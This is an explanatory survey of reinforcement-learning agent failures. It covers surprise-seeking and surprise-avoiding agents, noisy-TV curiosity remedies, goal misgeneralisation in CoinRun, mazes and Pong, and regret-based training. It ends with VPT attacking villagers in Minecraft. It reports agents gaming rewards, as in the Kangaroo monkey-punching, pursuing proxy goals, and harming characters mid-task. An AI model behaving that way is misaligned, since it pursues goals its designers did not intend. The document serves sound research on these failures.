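A familiar situation has a high probability and earns more than a strange one. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning.

Now put a curious agent and a surprise-avoiding agent in a room that is completely dark, with nothing in it that moves or makes a sound. Every picture is black. After a while both agents expect black with a probability of 1, and log 1 is zero. The table gives the reward per step in this room and three others, after a stay long enough for each agent to learn what to expect:

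| Room | Curious agent, −log p | Surprise-avoiding agent, log p |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, nothing changes | 0 | 0 |
| Bright, nothing changes | 0 | 0 |
| 16 pictures in a fixed order | 0 | −2.77 |
| Television with 16 random channels | 2.77 | −2.77 |

An agent in the dark room gets zero reward under both formulas. Zero is the lowest reward the curious agent can get, so it leaves for any place with something left to learn. The surprise-avoiding agent has no reason to leave, because it can't get more than zero here. This difference in behavior comes only from the sign of the reward and doesn't depend on monsters.

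The two agents also respond differently to a fixed slideshow. The curious agent predicts each picture from the one before, so its reward fades once it has learned the order. The surprise-avoiding agent's reward depends only on how common each picture is, so the slideshow is as bad for it as random channels.

An agent gets the same reward in an unchanging room whether the room is dark or bright, but a dark room is more likely to look the same from one moment to the next. This complicates the test with dark and bright rooms proposed for Minecraft. A curious agent might enter a dark, empty room a few times and then stay away, just like an agent that had learned to treat darkness as a sign of danger. To tell the two agents apart, experimenters would have to make the dark and bright rooms equally dull.

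### The dark-room problem

Philosophers and neuroscientists discussed the dark-room problem before anyone built a surprise-avoiding game agent. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free-energy principle, a theory that living things act to keep their surprise low. Critics objected that an animal could do this by sitting in a dark room until it starved. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has repeated the objection more recently, in a passage quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*.

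Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what an animal expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes two measures. The critics have in mind H(S), the average surprise of the situations S that an animal meets, judged only by how varied they are. The theory concerns H(S|m), the surprise of those situations under the animal's own model m, which evolution and experience have shaped. An animal that expects to be fed and watered would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* remarks that a bat might not mind the darkness.

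The same arithmetic shows how the reply works for an agent with fixed expectations about 17 pictures, one black and 16 others. If the agent expects black only 1% of the time and the others equally often, black gives a reward of log 0.01 = −4.61 per step and each of the others gives log(0.99/16) = −2.78. The agent should therefore leave the dark room, even for the random television. A bat-like agent that expects black 90% of the time gets −0.11 in the dark and −5.08 for any other picture, so it should stay.

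This answers the objection for animals, but it raises the question of where the expectations come from. In a game agent, fixed expectations work much like a reward function, and somebody has to write them. An agent that learns its expectations only from its own recent experience will soon expect darkness if it sits in the dark. Berseth and colleagues supplied expectations by filling their agent's memory with Tetris boards in a pattern they had chosen, such as a checkerboard, and the agent then arranged its blocks to match.

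Later versions of Friston's theory add a second remedy, a term that favours actions from which the agent expects to learn something. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), this term has the same value for every action in a common kind of simple model, so it cannot influence what the agent does. It does affect the agent's behaviour when the agent's location determines how well it sees. The term could therefore give the agent a reason to walk towards the light, but only if the model includes the blurring of the agent's view by darkness.

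### Surprise-avoiding agents in games

Berseth and colleagues accept that their agent may find a trivial solution in a world where nothing happens by itself. They chose unstable worlds, where doing nothing leads to surprising situations. In Tetris, blocks keep falling and pile up in new ways. The only way to keep the board looking familiar is to clear rows, and the agent learned to do this without receiving any points. By the end of training it no longer lost games, and it played about as well as an agent trained on the real objective. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it learned to avoid fireballs, because being hit looks unlike the rest of the game.

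In Tetris, curious agents built increasingly varied piles instead of clearing rows. A simulated humanoid that sought novelty jumped off the cliff it was supposed to stay on, because it could fall in many different ways.

An agent trained to avoid surprise may also have to go through some first. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and it can escape to a safe room through doors whose positions change each time. As in the dark room, nothing happens there. The surprise-avoiding agent did not explore enough to find the room. When the researchers added a reward for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in exchange for less later.

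None of these experiments included an empty dark room. Minecraft would provide one, because players can wait out the night in a sealed hole where the screen stays black. A surprise-avoiding agent that found such a hole should stay there during the day too. Berseth and colleagues also expected their method to do poorly in most Atari games, where little happens until the player acts.

### Waiting to be attacked

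A curious agent usually avoids death if it finds the restart predictable. Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) report a possible case of the reverse in *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*.

The agent AutoExplore was built to collect varied footage for training a world model, a network that generates the next frames of a game from earlier frames and the player's actions. AutoExplore earns a reward when the world model is uncertain about the next frame. The model divides each frame into patches and predicts which of 1,024 codes each patch will have. A patch adds nothing to the reward if the model gives one code all the probability, and adds the most if it gives every code the same probability. Because most of a frame stays still, the reward averages only the most uncertain quarter of the patches.

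Savov and colleagues trained the agent separately in three platform games. In each game, it learned to run forwards, jump over obstacles and deal with enemies, because new scenery is hard to predict. In Smurfs, however, it sometimes waited for an enemy to attack. The character then vanished and the camera moved before the character reappeared, which seems to have made the world model's predictions less certain. The agent tried to avoid flying enemies, so it was not drawn to everything that could hurt it.

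The researchers noticed this by watching the agent. They did not count how often it waited or test their explanation, but the training procedure makes the explanation plausible. They kept the world model fixed while training the agent and updated it only afterwards, so the agent could earn as much reward from an unpredictable reappearance the hundredth time as the first. If they updated the model during the agent's training and the waiting stopped, that would support their explanation.

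It is also debatable whether the waiting was a fault, because the researchers wanted footage that their model could not yet predict, and a vanishing character provides some. The waiting would clearly be a failure if the agent kept collecting the same few seconds of footage instead of exploring the rest of the game.

### Curiosity that ignores noise

An agent would not get stuck at a television if it earned rewards only for what it can still learn. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding agents for prediction errors in 1991 and, in a second paper that year, for reducing those errors. Burda and colleagues knew of such methods in 2018 but thought they required too much computation for large experiments.

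Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, made the idea cheaper. Their program trains a second network to estimate how large the forward model's error was before its latest update, and the reward is the improvement:

r = log(expected old error) − log(new error)

If the error for a new kind of door falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent earns 0.47. If the error for a television stays at 0.9, the agent earns nothing. It also earns nothing for a dark room it already knows, so this reward makes the television no more attractive than the dark room.

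Hou and colleagues tested the method in MountainCar, a simple driving task, with an added control that froze the car and showed random numbers. They measured how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent covered:

| Curiosity reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
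| Prediction error, ignoring what the agent cannot influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Rewarding improvement worked best with noise, but two of the other rewards led to more exploration without it. The drops are larger than the noise's attraction alone would cause, because any agent that used the control lost time while the car stood still, even if it had no interest in random numbers. In Montezuma's Revenge, the new method needed no more than 20 million steps to begin scoring well, while RND needed at least 40 million.

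Bhaskara and Wang instead subtract an estimate of the error that will remain after training. A second network learns this estimate, an easier task than predicting the events themselves. Their agent learned faster and more accurately than agents using prediction error, visit counts or RND, but they tested it only in a small grid world.

Disagreement among several forward models also distinguishes noise from novelty. The models make different predictions about an unfamiliar room, but with enough data they all predict the same average for random pictures. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, combined this disagreement measure with a deduction for things the agent has already investigated on the same planned route. They tested agents in three grid-world tasks with added noise that the agent could trigger. Agents using RND, prediction error or one of several other rewards almost stopped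 completing the tasks, while the two that relied purely on disagreement kept succeeding. The noise mattered much less in a button puzzle, where RND kept most of its coverage.

The harm a television does therefore depends on the task. In a test in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent that explored by pursuing a goal. Yet the noise lowered its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that another new method still covered an entire grid world with a noisy region, but full coverage doesn't show how long the agent stayed in the noise before leaving.

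These methods were built to deal with randomness, but dancing with skulls probably has a different cause, because a jump over a skull can be quite predictable and still be rare. Rewarding improvement might also end that habit once jumping taught the agent nothing new, but the tests measured coverage, success and scores, not how long agents stayed near danger.

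## An agent that runs to the right instead of collecting the coin

In CoinRun, a game of running and jumping, the agent earned points only for touching a coin. This reward matched what the designers wanted, which was not quite true for the agents that watched television or danced with skulls. But the coin lay at the right-hand end of every training level, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

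This is the best-known case of goal misgeneralisation, and at least two other groups have reproduced it. It is less clear what the agent learned instead of the intended goal, and whether "goal" is the right word for it.

### Moving the coin

The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters, saw blades and other obstacles. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, the algorithm Whidden used for Pokémon, on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million steps. The layouts varied too much for an agent to succeed by memorising a few routes, but the coin was always next to the end wall.

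In the test levels, the coin was at a random spot the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Agents from several training runs did the same.

An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it anyway, because the coin is often in its way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that their trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%. They think the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at staying alive. In one level, with the coin in plain view behind it, the trained agent jumped up and down against the end wall indefinitely.

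Langosco and colleagues similarly compared their agent with a policy that could not see the coin. The agent missed the coin less often than such a policy would, so the coin may still have attracted it a little.

### Mazes, keys and chests

The same researchers produced three more cases by changing one thing between training and testing:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
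| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | One yellow line, placed at random | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

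In the first maze, the agent is a mouse that earns points for reaching a piece of cheese. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a corner region, which they enlarged from one square to 16 squares across. The larger the region, the better the agents were at finding cheese elsewhere. But the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was already an unreliable guide at much smaller sizes.

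In the second maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and could not rely on location to find it. The test then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and neither choice was right or wrong. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 tests, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way. This counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

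In the third game, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns points. Keys were scarce in training, so every key was worth collecting. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still took detours to collect them all. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

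Collecting keys differs from running right because it is a real step towards the reward, like collecting shields in the game with monsters. The habit may also lose the agent little reward. If a detour for useless keys delays the last chest by 40 steps, the discount rate of 0.999 used in these experiments reduces that chest's value by only 4%. The loss becomes serious when time runs out, as it did for the agents that chased their inventory.

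### Two explanations of the same rewards

Imagine someone who sees only the rewards from training and considers two hypotheses, "the game pays for reaching the coin" and "the game pays for reaching the end". The evidence changes the odds between them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(rewards | coin) / P(rewards | end)

In every training level, the hypothesis that the coin gives the reward and the hypothesis that reaching the end does both predict 10 points at the end wall and nothing before it. The ratio of their likelihoods is therefore 1, so seeing more levels doesn't change the odds between them. Someone who starts out thinking the end is 99 times as likely as the coin to be the source of the reward still thinks so after 100,000 levels. A proxy such as darkness in Minecraft would raise the same difficulty if every dark place in training had monsters.

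A single level where the coin is halfway along and earns 10 points would be enough to rule out the second hypothesis. But a network doesn't keep a list of hypotheses, and training changes it gradually, only to the extent that a different action would have earned more. Suppose that 2% of levels have a moved coin and that an agent running right misses half of those coins. That agent loses 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 points per level on average, out of a possible 10.

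That small loss made a large difference in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of moved coins, and 2% was enough to make failures much rarer. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the experiments, read the graph as showing a fall to about a third. With 100,000 levels, 2% is still 2,000, so the agent had plenty of examples.

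The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when more of the coins had moved, possibly because they had learned that running right was not enough while they still lacked the skill to do anything else.

Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But the maze agents relied on the corner until the cheese was placed across a much larger region, so the amount of variation an agent needs depends on the game.

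### Telling a wrong goal from a failure

A formal definition has to separate goal misgeneralisation from capability failure. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ through a test level. In the first, an agent was trying to maximise some reward function R. In the second, a "device" followed a fixed rule d that links each observation to a move, without aiming at anything. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the reward functions or rules under consideration:

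p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over reward functions and the second over rules, and each η is the prior plausibility of a reward function or rule. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the test is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its paths. The same calculation indicates which goal the policy seems to pursue, because some reward functions make its paths more likely than others.

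The researchers tested the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, using paths they generated themselves to imitate success and failure, and it classified both kinds correctly. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position was about eight million times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. A path that wandered at random until it came across a memorised route was about 14 times as likely under the second.

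However, their devices could observe only the type of square directly ahead. A device that also knew its own position could follow a rule such as "go up and right until you reach the corner", and might explain the first path as well as an agent would. The result therefore depends on which rules the definition allows. The calculation also becomes impractical in large games, and Langosco and colleagues did not do it for CoinRun.

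Armstrong and colleagues use a simpler definition, in which goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent behaves like a good maximiser of both R and some second reward function R′ in training, but only of R′ in the test. This definition does not rely on the concept of devices, but someone still has to propose R′.

Neither version specifies how low the reward must be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests judging serious harm against what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. By that standard, the CoinRun agent does no harm, because without an agent nobody would collect the coin either.

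### Colour, shape and chance

If the rewards fit two goals equally well, something else must determine which one the agent learns. In CoinRun, it may be the simplicity of the actions, since moving as far right as possible is an easy rule to learn. Simplicity of actions cannot explain the preference for a yellow gem over a red line, because both objects were placed at random.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied that preference by training more than 1,000 agents. They first found that the original test was uneven. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They then built a simpler 5-by-5 maze in which both shapes were always visible and training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours.

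The researchers then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When they were offered a green line instead of the red one, many chose the line.

The explanation seems to be how computers store colour. A picture reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both red and green. An agent can find a yellow line by using only one of these grids, and the reward is the same whichever it uses. On a black background, the choice has the following consequences:

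| Grid the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible |

An agent that relies on green will go to the gem when the alternative is a red line, because it cannot see the line. A green line could reverse its choice, so choosing the gem does not show that the agent prefers colour to shape. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and offered a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred the red line as the green one.

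This preference explained about 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, but not all of it. One agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

The researchers trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the random seed. Only one was good at the task and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who trained five or ten agents would almost certainly have missed it.

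Brown and Young found the opposite in their mazes, where shape usually mattered more than colour. They used different objects, colours and levels, so the two results do not conflict, but together they show that agents do not always prefer colour.

The order of training also mattered. When the second object shared a feature with the first, agents developed a stronger preference for that feature and learned much less about the second object's other feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring may have little preference for rings, because going to anything red already works.

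### Pong agents that watch the other paddle

The proxies so far were places and objects that the agent moved towards, but an agent can also use a proxy as a source of information. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay. An agent can therefore tell roughly how high the ball is by looking at its opponent's paddle.

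In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied agents whose decisions people can read as a series of simple comparisons. They found that one agent, playing Pong, chose its moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball were more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

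To check whether ordinary neural networks had learned the same trick, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The networks' scores fell to the level of random play. Before the test, a common method for highlighting the important parts of the picture had marked the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be playing for the right reasons. The method showed which parts of the picture affected the networks, but not how the networks used them.

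*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had earlier raised the same concern. Its agents learned to win more easily against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only when it was approaching. The paper concluded that agents trained against the first opponent would probably generalise badly and should not play against humans.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed their readable agents by removing the opponent from the agents' inputs and retraining them. The retrained agents could play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent. This fix works only if someone has already found the proxy, and it would be wrong for a game where the opponent's position matters.

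Delfosse and colleagues call the problem goal misalignment, but the test with the invisible paddle fits the definition of a capability failure better. The agents lost the information they needed and played at random, rather than competently pursuing another goal. An opponent that stays still after returning the ball makes a better test of goal misalignment, because the agent can still see the misleading paddle. If the agent lines up with that paddle while the ball goes past, it is competently following the wrong cue.

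### Easier games, worse scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to many Atari games. They argued that a low score on a harder version of a game proves little, since people also do worse on it, so they made games easier instead. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they made all the cars stand still.

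About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. Average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 games. They fell slightly in a robbery game with added police cars and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze layout.

The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of play at normal speed. They did much worse on most of the changed versions. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary networks, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Its average over a larger set of changed games was still higher than that of expert human players. Agents that received a list of objects and positions instead of a picture handled new colours well but often failed when the rules changed. The best of these agents lost less than 30% of its score in nine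 games.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts. That is likely in Pong, where Delfosse and colleagues identified the shortcut, but a fall in the score does not show what an agent was relying on. A road full of parked cars is easier for people because they know that parked cars stay still, but it is mainly a new image for a network that was not trained on such scenes. The people could also improve during the test, while the agents' networks stayed fixed.

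Reward hacking may explain part of the drop in another game. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child, but agents score more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. One of the easier versions removes the monkeys. An agent that had learned to punch them would lose its source of points there, even though it had correctly learned what the original game rewarded.

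The agents in these tests were fairly small networks that each learned a single game from scratch, so the results are weak evidence about the large general-purpose models of 2026.

### Does the agent have a goal?

Saying that the CoinRun agent "wants" to reach the end is a convenient way to describe its behavior. Three groups of findings are relevant to whether anything inside the agent corresponds to this "want".

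PPO trains a policy and a value function, which researchers call the actor and the critic. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall, and it continued to the right in all 114 tests. If the actor and critic had learned the same goal, the agent should have stopped at the wall, where the critic's estimate was highest. The actor seemed to have learned to move right, and the critic to value being next to the wall.

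This makes it hard to say what "the agent's goal" is. It also suggests that the policy may have learned only to press right and avoid obstacles, which would produce the same behavior. In training, the correct move near the wall was almost always to the right, and no level continued beyond the wall. In practice, the result also means that a critic with accurate estimates would not guarantee a policy with the right goal.

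Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, the inner search for a goal that the Minecraft survival team suspected in VPT. Goal misgeneralisation can occur without this search, and a network that does search might pursue the right objective, or pursue it by means that nobody wants. The two ideas are separate, though early discussions often treated them together.

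The evidence of something like search is better in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a network that represents whole sequences of future moves. These plans influence what the network does, and they improve when it gets more time to compute. Nobody has reported anything similar in the CoinRun agent, which can do well by reacting to what is on the screen.

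An agent can have a goal without using search, however. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a behavioural test of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed. The ordinary CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level even when it is guaranteed the coin, so by this test it does not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops running to the end when the coin is right in front of it, so it does intend to get the coin.

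By a similar standard, the agents in Brown and Young's mazes had fairly consistent preferences, although training had never required them to rank objects consistently. The researchers used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in other pairs. The predictions were right about 90% of the time.

### Inside the CoinRun and maze networks

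Researchers have also looked for goals inside the networks. An earlier study of CoinRun had found a feature that seemed to detect coins and raise the critic's estimate. When jbkjr and Langosco used the same tools on levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate, and no single feature detected it in every setting. The network from the earlier study also ran past the coin when they tested it.

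Jacob Hilton, who worked on the earlier study, said that the comparison was not exact. The new test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, and the researchers had picked out the important features on those levels. The network might still have detected coins in a way that this method missed. The evidence shows that the network's response to a coin depends on the coin's position, but not that the network learned nothing about coins.

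The results for the maze agent are clearer. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 by 5 corner region. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separated at some point. It reached the cheese in 71% of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

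The researchers could predict which way the agent went 82% of the time using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner and from the fork. Even after accounting for the length of the actual path, the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line. Straight-line distance is a poor guide when a wall stands between the agent and the cheese, so this looks more like a response to nearby cheese than careful planning.

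Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the map of the maze. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

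Raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze as if cheese were there. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the 11 channels are probably not the only ones involved.

These experiments are good evidence that the network represents the position of a target and uses it to choose moves. Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals that depend on context, but the network does not have a simple setting for each goal that can be turned up and down. Subtracting the pattern associated with cheese made the agent ignore cheese, but adding more of it had no effect. Adding the pattern for the corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

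### Choosing levels by regret

Mixing in levels with moved coins works if the designers know that the coin's position matters. But they may not have thought of it, and levels that reveal the problem may be rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method of searching for such levels automatically.

The method relies on regret, which is the difference between what the best possible policy would earn on a level θ and what the current policy π earns:

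G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected return under the true reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Regret is low on a level that no agent can solve and high on a level that the agent fails but a better agent would solve. Minimax regret training searches for the policy whose worst-case regret across levels is smallest.

The agent that always heads for the red room has an average regret of only 0.001, but its maximum regret is 1, so a program that selects levels by regret will always choose the level where the agent fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy is within a small amount ε of the minimax optimum, its expected return is also within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. A policy that loses more than ε by pursuing a proxy therefore can't be that close to the optimum.

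In practice, a program keeps a store of levels on which the agent's regret seems highest and trains the agent on those. Suppose one level in 1,000 has cheese away from the corner and the store holds 4,000 levels. After sampling a million levels, the program will have found about 1,000 of these. If the agent does worse on them than on any others, they all stay in the store and make up a quarter of it, so the agent meets them 250 times as often. Once it has learned to go to the cheese, its regret on them falls and other levels take their place.

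Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid games. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in rare ones. The researchers varied the share of rare levels from one in 100,000 to one in 10.

With ordinary training in the dish game, it was enough for 1% of levels to be of the rare kind. In the corner game and in keys and chests, agents pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of levels were of that kind, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun may not be enough in other games. In the corner game, every version of the regret method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The most advanced version, which also created new levels by slightly changing stored ones, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was of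 the rare kind.

That last result depended on knowing the exact best possible return, which the researchers calculated with a separate maze-solving program. In most games nobody can do this. The practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, but this performed badly in keys and chests, where combining it with the method that edits levels gave worse results than ordinary training.

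The likely reason is that an agent with a strong bias toward collecting keys seldom opens all three chests in a rare level. If it has never opened more than one there, and still opens one on average, its estimated regret is zero, although a better agent would earn two more points. An ordinary level on which it once opened three chests and now averages 2.5 has an estimated regret of 0.5. The program therefore favors the ordinary level, because the agent's failure to open more chests in the rare level keeps that level's estimated regret low.

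The method also cannot select levels that it never encounters. When no training level separated the goal from the proxy, the method helped only if the program's edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy for cases where the agent can see new levels but gets no rewards in them. Their company's proprietary program compares pictures from training with pictures from the new levels and produces two candidate reward functions. In CoinRun, these amounted to reaching the end and getting the coin. The ordinary agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, while an agent that pursued the average of the two candidates got it in 65.4%. When a person chose the right candidate and the agent trained on it, the figure was 71.7%. They tested the method only in CoinRun, where the two candidates were easy to tell apart.

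Minimax regret doesn't need such a choice because it assumes that the reward is correct even in the rarest levels. But designers usually write a reward with ordinary levels in mind. If an unusual level contains a loophole like the recipe-book glitch in Minecraft, an agent that doesn't exploit it has high regret there, and the program will keep returning the agent to that level until it learns to do so.

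## A Minecraft agent that attacks villagers standing under leaves

VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft agent, often walks up to a villager in brown clothes standing still under the leaves of a tree and starts punching. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) staged this scene in *Interpretability in Action*, and VPT killed the villager in roughly 30% of episodes. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin even when it was in plain view, but VPT's habit may come from a failure to recognise what it is looking at.

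The researchers saw this often enough to rule out chance, but only in one trained network. They call it goal misgeneralisation, though the agent could also have the right goal and misrecognise what it sees. A 2026 study of 140 retrained versions of VPT found that agents that otherwise play equally well kill at widely different rates.

### Why VPT starts with a tree

Videos of Minecraft show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so a network cannot learn to copy the player directly from them. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements, then used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that works out each action from the frames before and after it. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings it had not trained on. The researchers then used it to label the actions in about 70,000 hours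 of internet videos. They had found about 270,000 hours but left out other game modes and footage with logos or the player's face.

VPT first learned to imitate the players in these videos, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After more training on videos of early play, it collected about four times as many logs. It was then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. It received an eighth of a point for each log, up to eight logs, and 8/3 points for a diamond, about 21 times as much as for a log. The finished agent makes an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes.

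All the tools on the way to the pickaxe require wood. In nearly every game, VPT first goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and starts crafting.

Breaking a log takes 60 attacks in a row. An agent that attacked with a probability of 99% at each step would complete all 60 only 55% of the time, while one with a probability of 99.99% would succeed 99.4% of the time. Training therefore pushes the attack probability close to 100% when the agent is in front of a tree, and Jucys and colleagues found that VPT's is often above 99.99% there.

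### A villager in place of a trunk

The researchers knew that image-recognition networks often rely on features that merely tend to accompany an object. Animals do this too, as when male Australian jewel beetles mistake brown beer bottles for females. An oak in Minecraft is a brown column under green leaves, so the researchers guessed that VPT might mistake a villager in brown for a trunk.

The researchers first looked for villagers standing under leaves in ordinary villages. VPT sometimes attacked them, but they quickly ran away and it stopped attacking. The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager, leaving leaves and some logs overhead, and put four invisible blocks around the villager to hold it in place. VPT attacked this "villager-tree" most of the time. Killing the villager took about 20 punches.

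The barriers kept the villager from escaping, so an attack that in a village would have ended after a punch or two could continue until the villager died. They may not have made the villager look any more like a tree.

In another test, VPT started at an equal distance from two such villagers, one on the left and one on the right. In roughly 100 episodes from the same starting scene, it went left about half the time and right about half the time. In several episodes it ignored both and ran to trees further away, and once it turned round and walked away. VPT's network always gives the same probabilities for the same sequence of frames, but the program picks each action at random according to those probabilities, and small early differences can lead the agent somewhere else.

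### What the network responds to

VPT's memory holds only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, although the agent needs three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. Its attention mechanism determines how much each of those frames contributes to the next decision. Jucys and colleagues found that this mechanism gives most weight to the last three or four frames and to a few older ones, such as the moment when a block broke. When they showed the agent 128 frames of plain red while it was chopping a tree, its attack probability returned to nearly 100% within a few frames of the game reappearing. The decision to attack therefore seems to depend mainly on the current view, although an agent with no memory barely managed to chop one log.

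The researchers also recorded a 15-second episode in which VPT ran to the villager, punched it for a few seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above. For each frame, they switched off the attention mechanism's 8,192 outputs one at a time. This noticeably changed the attack probability only in frames where VPT's choice was already uncertain, and not in those where it was almost certain to attack. They did not test combinations of outputs, so the part of the network that causes the attack is still unknown.

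Other results fit the idea that VPT confuses villagers with trunks:

- Maps of the parts of the picture that most affect the network showed that, from a distance, VPT responds more to a tree's leaves than to its trunk.
- A picture of the activity in one of the network's early layers showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree.
- After attacking the villager in one episode, VPT opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree. The inventory was empty.

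Each of these clues is weak. Similar maps suggested that the Pong agents were watching the ball when they were relying on the opponent's paddle. Later layers might distinguish the villager from the tree even if an early one does not. The agent may also open the inventory as the next step in a routine, regardless of what it has just hit.

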